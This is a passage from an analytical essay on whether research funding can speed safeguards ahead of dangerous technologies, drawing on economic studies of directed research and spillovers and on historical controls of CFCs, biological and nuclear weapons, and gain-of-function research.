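The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan. The initiative planned a driverless army vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The vehicle followed a road at about 3 kilometres an hour in 1985 and about 20 in 1987, but it was far from useful in combat, and DARPA ended the vehicle project before 1990. The initiative's work on speech recognition, in which DARPA tested rival systems on shared recordings, went better.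 In 1988 Carnegie Mellon University's Sphinx could recognise continuous speech from unfamiliar speakers with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Sphinx relied more on statistics learned from recordings than on rules written by experts.

The abilities that both programmes wanted eventually arrived, mostly through large neural networks, the technology behind today's general-purpose models. Neither programme had focused mainly on these. An important step came in 2012, when a team at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a network trained on two graphics processors designed for video games. People who bought games had paid for much of that hardware's development. Japan and DARPA had picked worthwhile goals in the early 1980s, but that didn't help them pick the method that would achieve them.

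DARPA later tried paying for the result instead, offering a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross a desert course and leaving the method to the competitors. No vehicle finished in 2004, but five did in 2005, and Stanford University's winning car relied heavily on machine learning. The $2 million prize understates the cost, because the teams spent their own money and built on two decades of research, some of which DARPA had funded. Still, the agency reached its goal without having to guess the best design.

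### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A history of missions can't show how much difference the money made, because nobody can observe the same years without it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied the narrower question of how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic. He used records from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Scientists usually propose their own topics to the NIH, but it also sets aside money for particular subjects and calls for proposals on them.

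Myers formed about 20.2 million pairs of scientists and targeted calls, and scored how similar each call was to the scientist's previous publications. Scientists applied in only about one in 1,800 cases. He compared how strongly similarity and money affected the decision to apply, allowing for the extra competition that more money attracts. In one version of the analysis, a call one standard deviation more similar to a scientist's past work raised the chance of an application by 17.5 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more money raised it by 4.1 in 10,000.

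Moving a scientist one standard deviation further from their past work took about a fourfold increase in expected funding. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in *The elasticity of science* (2018) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, estimated the increase at $1 million a year. This is a small change in topic. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine next and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. The effect is also very uneven. Being in the top percentile of similarity to a call matters about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

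These costs may be higher than a typical funder would face. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, which suggests that scientists already found some of the topics unattractive. In the draft, Myers concluded that directed and undirected research had similar costs and benefits. The published version is more favourable to directed research, because targeted calls seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Myers also studied scientists who already had a record of publications, whereas a funder with ten years can train new ones. The result gives a funder with only a year or two a reason to back safeguards that experts in nearby subjects can work on. Warp Speed, for example, could move quickly partly because its researchers already worked on vaccines.

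### Fuel prices and car engines

Companies can be easier to redirect because they follow the market. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) studied whether expensive fuel pushes the car industry towards cleaner engines in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*. They counted patents from 3,412 companies and individual inventors between 1986 and 2005, including only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States because these are usually the valuable ones. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and patents on internal combustion engines as dirty.

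Carmakers depend on different countries for their sales, so a fuel tax rise in one country affects some companies more than others. The study estimated each company's exposure from where it had patented before 1986. A 10 per cent higher fuel price went with about 10 per cent more clean patents and 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. More expensive electricity went with fewer clean patents, as one would expect if companies were responding to the running costs of each kind of car. Growing public concern about the climate could in principle explain the fuel price results, but it would not obviously explain the electricity result.

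The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Aghion and colleagues analysed fuel taxes instead of fuel prices, a 10 per cent higher tax was associated with only about 4 per cent more clean patents, and they found no clear effect on clean patents when they used an alternative statistical method. Government research subsidies had no detectable effect on clean patents, but they were associated with more patents on fuel-efficient combustion engines, and most of the subsidy money was for energy efficiency.

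Past research also strongly influenced what companies patented. Those with many dirty patents tended to produce more of them, as the theory of directed technical change predicts. In the study's simulation, the stock of clean patents overtakes the dirty stock well after 2030 if fuel prices stay at their 2005 level, and in 2020 if they rise permanently by 40 per cent. These projections cover only patents, which can go unused for years.

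Even so, this is good evidence that governments can move a whole industry's research without choosing the projects. A fuel tax encourages the substitute and discourages the riskier technology. It works because officials can measure fuel, but a government would have much more trouble taxing the harmful uses of an AI model separately from the useful ones.

### Solar power

Solar power is the standard example of a substitute that policy made competitive. Solar panels cost more than $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s, in today's money, and well under $1 by 2020. Over that period the price fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number of panels ever made doubled. At that rate, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold increase) cut the price by about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

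Governments paid for many of those doublings. Space agencies bought early solar cells for satellites, Japan subsidised rooftop panels from 1994, and a German law from 2000 guaranteed panel owners a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, built larger factories to meet the demand and learned to make panels more cheaply.

The price curve alone doesn't prove that the subsidies caused the fall, because cheaper panels also sell better. Some of the fall would have come anyway from progress in other industries. Coppens, Dietz and Venmans (2025), in *Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change*, give the example of smartphone batteries, whose development can make electric cars cheaper. But they think solar cells would still be expensive if nobody had installed them on a large scale. Economists haven't settled how to model this.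 Of the 22 families of climate-economy models that Coppens and colleagues surveyed, most treated technical progress as independent of climate policy. That seems hard to believe for solar, because few people would have bought panels at the market price in the 1990s, and manufacturers wouldn't have expanded their factories without orders.

The subsidies for buyers also left the choice of design open, so they didn't depend on any one design succeeding. In 2009, by contrast, the US government guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, which made tube-shaped solar panels without the usual silicon. The price of ordinary silicon panels then collapsed, and Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011. The government was right that solar power would get cheap, but it lost its money because it had backed one design.

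### How typical are the famous missions?

Apollo and the Manhattan Project are famous because they worked, so they are weak evidence of how often missions succeed. Batbaatar, Larsson and colleagues (2024), in *The State of the Entrepreneurial State*, searched for every empirical study of a mission and ended up with 28 papers covering 49 missions. Of those missions, 29 were still running, 16 counted as successes and 4 as failures.

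Batbaatar and colleagues don't trust the 80 per cent success rate among finished missions, because researchers tend to study missions that survived long enough to leave records, and agencies have reasons to play down failures. If researchers were six times as likely to write up a success as a failure, the same 20 cases would fit a true success rate of only 40 per cent. None of the studies compared a mission's benefits with its costs or with other uses of the money. Only about half of the missions had a deadline.

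Technological and agricultural missions did better than those with social or ecological aims. Batbaatar and colleagues connect this with an argument by the economist Richard Nelson, who asked in 1977 why a country that could put people on the Moon couldn't teach poor children to read. In 2011, he still thought the main obstacle was often a lack of knowledge, more than a lack of political will. But technological missions can also fail, as did the Metroliner, an American high-speed rail programme from the Apollo years.

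More recent evidence hasn't resolved the question. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 241 active missions in September 2025. Its *Forging New Frontiers in Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* concludes that missions haven't yet had enough time to prove their effectiveness, and warns of "mission-washing", in which officials attach the label to ordinary programmes. *Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies for Net Zero*, also from the OECD, covers 101 missions to cut greenhouse gas emissions and calls the evidence of impact "largely anecdotal". Many of these missions lacked measurable targets and had weak links to the people who would have to deploy the results, but the OECD considers most of them a marked improvement on older research policies. The OECD wrote *Forging New Frontiers* with people who run missions, so any bias in it is more likely to be favourable.

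Selection is therefore a serious problem for estimating the odds of success. It matters less for the narrower claim that money and prices can redirect research, because Myers included scientists who ignored a call, and Aghion and colleagues included companies that stayed with combustion engines.

### Choosing the target without choosing the method

A funder can reasonably expect to speed up a technology when the goal is definite and most of the science already exists. Quantum-resistant encryption is a good candidate. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for proposals in 2016, cryptographers already had several mathematical approaches, and governments could require their own agencies to adopt the winners. The institute was also wise to keep considering several approaches. In 2022, two researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a scheme that had survived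 years of review, in about an hour. Funders have less reason to expect faster progress in AI alignment. Researchers can test models for particular kinds of bad behaviour, but they have no agreed test that would show the problem is solved, and more money may not produce the missing ideas in time.

Even with a good target, funders rarely know which method will reach it first. They usually either support several methods at once, as Warp Speed did, or pay for the result and let others choose the method, as DARPA and the German solar law did. Both approaches work well when the methods are about equally safe, as silicon panels and Solyndra's tubes were. In AI, the method can matter as much as the goal. If a government offers a prize for software that repairs security flaws, the quickest way to win may be to train a more capable general-purpose model, and the government will then have paid for whatever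 else that model can do.

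## How much research pays off outside its intended field?

Researchers who set out to solve one problem often solve another. People usually illustrate this with stories of lucky discovery, but the stories cover several kinds of discovery. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, sorted them by whether the researchers had a definite problem in mind and which problem their discovery solved.

| What the researchers wanted | What they found | Example |
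|---|---|---|
| An answer to a definite problem | That answer, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear had spent ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat when a mixture of rubber and sulphur accidentally touched a hot stove |
| An answer to a definite problem | An answer to a different problem | Pfizer tested Viagra as a treatment for chest pain and found that it treated erectile dysfunction |
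| Nothing in particular | An answer to a problem people already had | Horace Wells saw a man injure his leg under laughing gas without feeling pain, and began using the gas as an anaesthetic |
| Nothing in particular | An answer to a later problem | Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask that cracked but held together, and later used the idea for safety glass in cars |

Goodyear's accidental discovery was not a spillover, because he found what he was looking for. Viagra was one, since research funded for one purpose produced a treatment for another. Safety glass is an example of the hardest kind of spillover to forecast, because Bénédictus found the solution before he knew about the problem.

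Scientists often cite serendipity as a reason to fund basic research. Yaqub replies that targeted research produces serendipity too, so serendipity isn't automatically a reason to favour either kind. By the same reasoning, a funder can't avoid unintended results by paying only for projects with a narrow goal.

The classification also depends on how long after the discovery it is made. Roy Plunkett was looking for a non-toxic refrigerant when he discovered Teflon, which at first was too expensive to be useful. The builders of the atomic bomb then used it for gaskets that had to resist a corrosive uranium gas, and non-stick pans came later. Depending on the year, a reviewer could have classified Teflon as a curiosity, a contribution to a weapon or a kitchen product.

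Stories like these can't show how common spillovers are. Yaqub collected cases that someone had already called serendipitous, and required only that they be plausible. One of them traces modern chemotherapy to doctors who examined soldiers exposed to mustard gas in 1943, but doctors at Yale had treated a cancer patient with a related chemical in 1942.

### Tracing inventions back to their origins

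In the 1960s the US Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight to find out whether its spending on research had produced better weapons. Its teams studied 20 weapons systems and identified about 700 research steps that had made them better than their predecessors. They classed 91 per cent of the steps as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only 0.3 per cent of all the steps came from science not directed at a practical need.

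The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research in the United States, commissioned a study that found nearly the opposite. TRACES (1968) worked back from five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope. About 70 per cent of the roughly 340 steps behind them were research with no practical mission. In 1976 the physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps worked back from ten advances in heart and lung medicine, such as open-heart surgery. They judged that 41 per cent of the essential research had no clinical purpose at the time.

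Much of the disagreement comes from how far back the investigators looked. Hindsight covered roughly the 20 years before each weapon and counted only improvements over the weapon's predecessor, so it left out the older physics that both relied on. TRACES went back 50 years or more and found that research without a practical mission peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Most of that research would have fallen outside Hindsight's period.

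The choice of starting points also mattered. A weapon that a department ordered is likely to depend on research that the department also ordered, whereas the electron microscope obviously has roots in physics. Each sponsor got a result that supported its own budget. In 2003, Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's analysis for newborn care and found the method unreliable. Using a different method, they classed only 2 to 21 per cent of the underlying research as basic.

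A funder couldn't use even a perfect version of these studies to predict what to expect from a new project. If one unrelated project in a thousand contributes to a breakthrough, investigators who start from the breakthrough will find that project and miss the other 999.

### Following grants forward

Economists now start with research funding and trace its results. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) used a quirk in how the NIH awards its medical research grants. Committees organised by scientific subject score the applications, and institutes organised mainly by disease fund them in order of rank until the money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good. If a field has four applications near the cutoff, it should expect two grants, and a third is extra funding that has little to do with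 the field's promise.

Azoulay and colleagues compared fields that received larger and smaller windfalls of NIH money, and estimated that an extra $10 million leads to 2.7 more patents by private companies. They counted patents related to the funded research even if the patents didn't cite it, so the estimate accounts for companies that cut their own research when the government pays for it. The uncertainty is wide, with a range from about zero to just over five patents.

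The same $10 million produced about 1.4 patents for the disease the institute was funding and 2.2 for other diseases. These are separate estimates and don't add up to the total. A simpler comparison that didn't use the windfalls gave 2.7 and 2.3. It is therefore fair to say that about half of the benefit fell outside the intended disease.

This is strong evidence that spillovers are common, but these are between closely related fields. Azoulay and colleagues describe how the National Cancer Institute might fund a study of cell division in frog embryos that also helps research on ageing, which is another medical use. Their analysis covered only patents by drug and biotechnology companies, so it could not have detected a use in agriculture or weapons.

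Energy research seems to spread further. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied US Department of Energy grants to small companies. Some states automatically add their own money to these grants, so technologies with the same federal funding can receive different totals depending on where the winning companies happen to be. For every patent that a grant recipient produced, others produced three more. About 60 per cent of these additional patents were produced in the United States, and many were in technologies substantially different from those the department had chosen to fund.

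The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* gives more detail from an earlier version of the study, which compared the wording of the department's calls for proposals with the wording of patents. The cost per extra patent was $2.31 million for classes that closely matched a call and $0.30 million once loosely related classes were included. At those rates, $10 million buys about 34 patents, of which only about 4, or one in eight, are close to what the department asked for. The estimate for close matches is imprecise, ranging from $1.43 million to $6.28 million, and similar wording is an imperfect sign that two technologies are related.

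For each patent that a recipient produced, other US inventors added about 0.5 closely matching patents, or 2.5 when matches are counted loosely. The National Academies call these figures spillover ratios, but they are unrelated to the spillover ratio in the exposure model, which compares how far a project brings forward a dangerous use with how far it brings forward a safeguard. Inventors outside the recipients' states did less work on the funded technologies, possibly because subsidised rivals had an advantage.

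Government research also seems to spread more widely than company research. The economist Arnaud Dyevre found that publicly funded patents rely more on science than private ones and draw citations from a wider range of patent classes.

### Defence and wartime research

Wars and elections change military budgets for reasons that have little to do with which industries are doing well. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) used these changes to study how government research spending affects private research, both in 26 industries across the OECD countries and in French companies. When a government spent 10 per cent more on research in an industry, private companies raised their own research spending there by 5 to 6 per cent. In US aerospace, $3.0 billion of defence research in 2002 led companies to spend an estimated $1.9 billion more on their own research.

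Private research also rose in the same industry abroad. More US defence money for chemicals, for example, led German chemical companies to do more research. A government that pays for a head start may therefore also speed up its rivals, which matters for a policy that depends on timing. But Moretti and colleagues looked for effects within the same industry, so they didn't measure how often research on aircraft helps medicine.

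During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, worth roughly $7.4 billion in today's money, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). In *America, Jump-started* (2023), Gross and Sampat found that the contracts created local clusters of technology companies whose effects lasted until at least the 1970s, and permanently shifted American invention towards the technologies the office had funded.

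That last result is encouraging for anyone who wants to steer research, because a large share of the benefit evidently went to the fields that were funded. The timing is less encouraging, since Gross and Sampat report in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* that the wartime medical programme had mixed results during the war and a large influence on medical science afterwards, especially in new subjects. A funder trying to finish a safeguard quickly could likewise get the intended benefit late, along with large unintended ones.

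### From video games to neural networks

Averages like these don't show how a spillover happens. Graphics chips are the most important example for AI, and each step of that spillover was a sensible response to what the previous one had made possible.

A video game has to calculate the colour of every point on the screen many times a second. A screen of 1,024 by 768 points that refreshes 60 times a second needs about 47 million colour values a second. Most of these calculations don't depend on one another, so in the 1990s chipmakers began selling graphics processors that did many simple calculations at once. Game designers then wanted to create their own effects for water and shadows, and from 2001 manufacturers let them program parts of the chip.

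Scientists realised that they could use graphics processors for calculations unrelated to graphics. They stored a grid of numbers as an image, had the processor draw a new image from it, and read the answer from the colours. This was awkward, and in 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, software that let people program its graphics processors for almost any purpose.

Training a neural network mostly involves multiplying grids of numbers, and a chip can compute each entry in the result separately, much as it computes each point on a screen. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford University reported that graphics processors could train some networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor. The Toronto team's victory in the 2012 image-recognition contest convinced many other researchers that graphics processors were useful for training. By 2017 Nvidia was adding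 circuits to its chips specifically for neural networks.

Nobody who bought a graphics card in 1999 could have foreseen that such chips would be used to run neural networks. By 2007, Nvidia was selling its chips for general use, so an observer could have predicted that they would speed up any task that splits into many independent calculations. It was much harder to predict how capable neural networks would become when they ran faster.

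Password guessing also splits up in this way. Websites usually store passwords in scrambled form, and a thief who steals the file can scramble guesses and look for a match. In October 2007, a few months after CUDA came out, the Russian company Elcomsoft announced that it was using graphics processors to recover passwords. In 2012 the security researcher Jeremi Gosney demonstrated a machine with 25 graphics processors that made about 350 billion guesses a second against one of the scrambling methods in Windows, fast enough to try every eight-character password in under six hours.

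A safeguard had existed since 1999, when two programmers published bcrypt, a scrambling method that is slow by design. Gosney's machine managed only about 71,000 guesses a second against it, and would have needed roughly 3,000 years to try every eight-character password. But many websites still used fast methods in 2012, and the spillover from video games mainly harmed those sites.

### From video cameras to electric cars

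In the 1970s Stanley Whittingham, a chemist at the oil company Exxon, developed a rechargeable lithium battery, partly with electric vehicles in mind. It contained lithium metal, which could catch fire, and Exxon later dropped the work. In 1980 John Goodenough's group at Oxford found a better material for one electrode. Five years later Akira Yoshino, at the Japanese company Asahi Kasei, replaced the lithium metal in the other electrode with a carbon material. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991 for video cameras, and electric cars used them later.

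Lithium-ion batteries were used in cameras before cars because cameras need much less energy. In 1991 the batteries cost about $7,500 per kilowatt-hour in 2018 dollars. At that price, a small 10-watt-hour camera battery cost about $75, which a customer might pay for a lighter camera, but a 50-kilowatt-hour car battery would have cost $375,000. Buyers of cameras, laptops and phones paid for the factories and the gradual improvements, and by 2018 the price had fallen by about 97 per cent, to about $9,000 for the same car battery. Tesla's first car, in 2008, ran on 6,831 cells of a type common in laptops.

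The same batteries could accurately be placed in different rows of Yaqub's classification, depending on where the story starts. If it starts at Exxon, the researchers reached their original goal by an unexpected route, whereas if it starts with Sony, a product for home video unexpectedly helped to replace petrol engines.

Lightweight rechargeable batteries also made small drones practical. Film-makers and hobbyists bought the drones first, and soldiers in Ukraine now attach explosives to similar machines. The batteries that help replace fossil fuels therefore also made a cheap weapon possible. The benefits of battery research are large enough that it wasn't a mistake, but a funder who considered only electric cars would have missed part of its effect on risk.

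### Why military effects can be slow

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* (2023) that general-purpose technologies such as electricity affect military power broadly and after a long delay. Electricity did so mainly by changing communications, ships and the factories that supplied everything else, rather than through one electric weapon. Each use needed further inventions, trained people and new ways of organising work. Countries that had already spread the technology through their civilian economies were best placed to benefit. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow a similar pattern.

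If they are right, defenders should have years to prepare for many of the military consequences of a general advance. But the delay comes from reorganising large institutions, which many attackers don't need to do. Password crackers, for example, needed only new software and a shop-bought graphics card. The delay is also likely to be shorter when a capability transfers between tasks inside an AI model, because no researcher has to notice the connection between them.

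### Direction matters more than size

A large spillover defeats differential technological development only if it favours dangerous uses. A vaccine project that unexpectedly leads to 50 treatments for other diseases has an enormous spillover, but it doesn't make an attack more likely. Another project might have a single unplanned result that does far more harm. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for better insecticides when he made tabun, the first of the modern nerve agents. Tabun blocks an enzyme that both insects and people need, and the German army adopted it as a weapon.

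Tabun was close to Schrader's intended field, insecticides, so how far a result lands from its intended field is a poor guide to its danger. It is better to ask whether the property that makes a technology useful is also the one an attacker would want. That is obviously possible for insecticides that act on an enzyme insects share with humans, but harder to see for a study of frog embryos. A funder can ask this before a project starts, though only about uses that someone has thought of.

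The economic studies don't separate spillovers that help protection from those that help attack. Azoulay and colleagues distinguish between diseases, and Myers and Lanahan distinguish between technologies, so a funder of safeguards can't get the spillover ratio it needs from their results. The finding that half the patents were for other diseases doesn't show that half the benefit went to attackers, or that none of it did.

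Patents are also a poor record of harm. Companies patent things they hope to sell, but criminals rarely patent their methods, and the US government keeps more than 5,000 patent applications secret for security reasons. A harmful invention that does receive a patent counts the same as a useful one, so refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer would have looked like a success in these data. Elcomsoft also applied for a patent on its method of recovering passwords.

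Project Hindsight comes closer to measuring direction, because its investigators started from weapons and traced the research behind them. Nearly all the recent steps they found came from research with a practical purpose, most of it military, which suggests that undirected civilian science seldom led to a new weapon within 20 years. This is mildly reassuring about governments that design weapons to order, but it is much weaker evidence about criminals and small groups, who mostly adapt civilian technology they can buy or copy.

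## Has a dangerous technology been slowed while related ones advanced?

Differential technological development also requires someone to hold back dangerous technologies. If the technology completion conjecture is right, a ban can only change when people obtain them. But the conjecture sets no limit on the delay. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and most of it went unbuilt until 1991, although Sandberg notes that workshops in Babbage's day could probably have made the parts. For most purposes, a delay of 170 years is as good as a permanent ban. No historical example could refute the conjecture, since someone may still build any technology that doesn't exist yet.

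The conjecture is therefore a weak reason to give up on slowing dangerous technologies. Nielsen's comparison of bans to door locks raises the more practical question of how much an imperfect ban delays a dangerous technology and how much useful work it holds up.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were releasing chlorine high in the atmosphere. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to a full phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Refrigeration and air conditioning continued with other chemicals, and makers of asthma inhalers could use CFCs for years longer because patients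 had no ready alternative.

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report how much of each ozone-depleting chemical they produce, import and export, and scientists can check the totals by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one major CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions were falling again by 2019. Countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals that the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

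The restrictions also sped up the development of substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when they looked likely again. Many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries agreed to cut those too.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same anthrax culture can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. Because the ban depends on purpose, civilian microbiology continued almost untouched, and by 1982 patients could buy insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria. But purpose is hard to verify, and the convention didn't set up an inspection body. A country that suspected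 cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto an investigation there.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes whose cover was civilian drug and vaccine research and which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists used genetic engineering, then a new civilian technique, to make bacteria that resisted antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a Biopreparat director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

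The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969 and turned part of its main laboratory into a cancer research centre, and the convention helped make that choice permanent. But civilian microbiology advanced on both sides of the Cold War, and in the Soviet Union it helped the weapons programme advance too. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would detect cheating.

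### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons can use the same enrichment plants. Natural uranium has about 140 other uranium atoms for each atom of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for a typical power reactor has about 24. Uranium for a typical bomb has only about one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. A plant that makes reactor fuel has removed most of the unwanted atoms, and the same machines can remove most of the rest.

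Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and kept the right to civil nuclear technology. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors measure nuclear material and use cameras and seals to check that nobody diverts it. Sandberg observes that governments couldn't keep the bomb's general secrets, but could restrict raw materials and key components because the engineering is difficult. He thinks political pressure has mattered more than the law.

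In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them, while about 30 run nuclear power stations. The weapons technology that did spread came largely through civil nuclear programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch plant that enriched uranium for power stations, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited only the sites it had declared. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a new agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

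These measures slowed the spread of nuclear weapons much more than their development. The countries that already had them kept building, and the world total reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some virologists deliberately make viruses more dangerous to learn which changes to watch for in nature. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that US advisers voted in 2012 to let researchers publish two such studies of a deadly bird flu in full. In 2014, after several safety lapses at government laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

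The pause initially affected 18 projects, seven of which later won exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022). It also stopped some low-risk influenza research. Undark interviewed affected virologists, including one at Johns Hopkins University who worked on seasonal flu. But other research on the same viruses continued. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine used a method for stabilising the spike protein that researchers had published for MERS in 2017, while the pause was still in force.

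At the end of 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, lists four projects that went through it. The reviewers approved two with conditions and rejected the riskiest parts of the other two. The approved projects had passed scientific review in 2013, but the disputed experiments weren't funded until 2019.

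Scientists disagree about whether safer methods could replace the risky experiments. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued in 2014 that safer methods could supply the information researchers wanted. He also doubted that the risky experiments were very useful for prediction, because a mutation that had severely weakened one flu strain in the laboratory later helped a related strain spread around the world. However, the government's reviewers found no safer method that would work as well for the two projects they approved.

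A slow review can also have the same effect as a ban. A coronavirus researcher told Undark that a funding application submitted in February 2022 was rejected in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that a stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It told officials to suspend federal funding for dangerous experiments and write a new policy within 120 days, but the policy took them more than 14 months.

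The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new species, if the consequences for society could be serious. If such an outcome is only a possibility, an independent board must first confirm that the project falls outside the ban. The policy applies to any biological agent, whereas officials previously worked from lists of agents.

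Compliance depends mainly on self-reporting by scientists. They must state in writing whether their work falls under the rules, and each year the board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists answer no. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The ban mostly excludes privately funded research, though institutions that take federal money must report it. Researchers may also design new biological agents on a computer if no country or organisation on a government list of concern is involved.

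A funding ban of this kind may only move the research to other funders. Sandberg gives the example of embryonic stem cell research, which private companies and states paid for after a 1996 law blocked most federal funding.

The new rules also affect research that seems fairly safe. Officials paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps such projects paused until the agency has its own detailed rules, which the policy required by mid-November. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even Lipsitch, who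 wants stricter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

Nobody knows whether these restrictions have prevented an accident. Serious accidents are rare, so a few years without one are weak evidence that the restrictions work, while the delays to useful research are easy to see.

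### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that someone might give bacteria genes from tumour viruses or new resistance to antibiotics. Scientists apparently complied, although nobody inspected their laboratories. Few of them could do this work yet, and no company was selling a product that depended on it.

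In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA experiments, with stricter precautions for riskier ones. The NIH issued formal rules in 1976. By then Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, had bred a safer strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that could barely survive outside a laboratory. In 1978 scientists used bacteria to make human insulin. The feared disasters didn't happen, and the NIH gradually relaxed its requirements. The NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the rules with a policy that covers all biohazards and reduces the burden on low-risk research.

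### Comparing the cases

| Case | Value to users | Substitute | Scarce input | Verification | Knowledge shared with permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | High | Other chemicals | Output of large factories | Fairly easy | Considerable |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Other weapons | None | Very hard | Nearly all |
| Nuclear weapons | High for governments | Protection by an ally | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Hard but workable | Considerable |
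| Pathogen enhancement | Mostly scientific, and disputed | Disputed | Public grants, but private money can replace them | Hard | Nearly all |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Not yet clear | None | Skilled laboratories | Informal | Nearly all |

The restrictions on ozone-depleting chemicals and nuclear weapons probably achieved the most, and both controlled something physical. Any chemist could find out how to make CFCs, but CFCs endanger the ozone layer only when factories produce them in huge quantities. A nuclear bomb needs material that is very hard to make. The spread of knowledge therefore did less damage than it would have if knowledge alone were enough to cause harm.

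Microbiologists need little more than skill and ordinary equipment to do dangerous experiments. The Biological Weapons Convention restricts work by its purpose, which leaves civilian science free but is easy to evade. A broad rule based on what an experiment might produce is harder to evade but stops some useful research. The recombinant DNA pause avoided much of this problem because it was short and the scientists could list the experiments that worried them.

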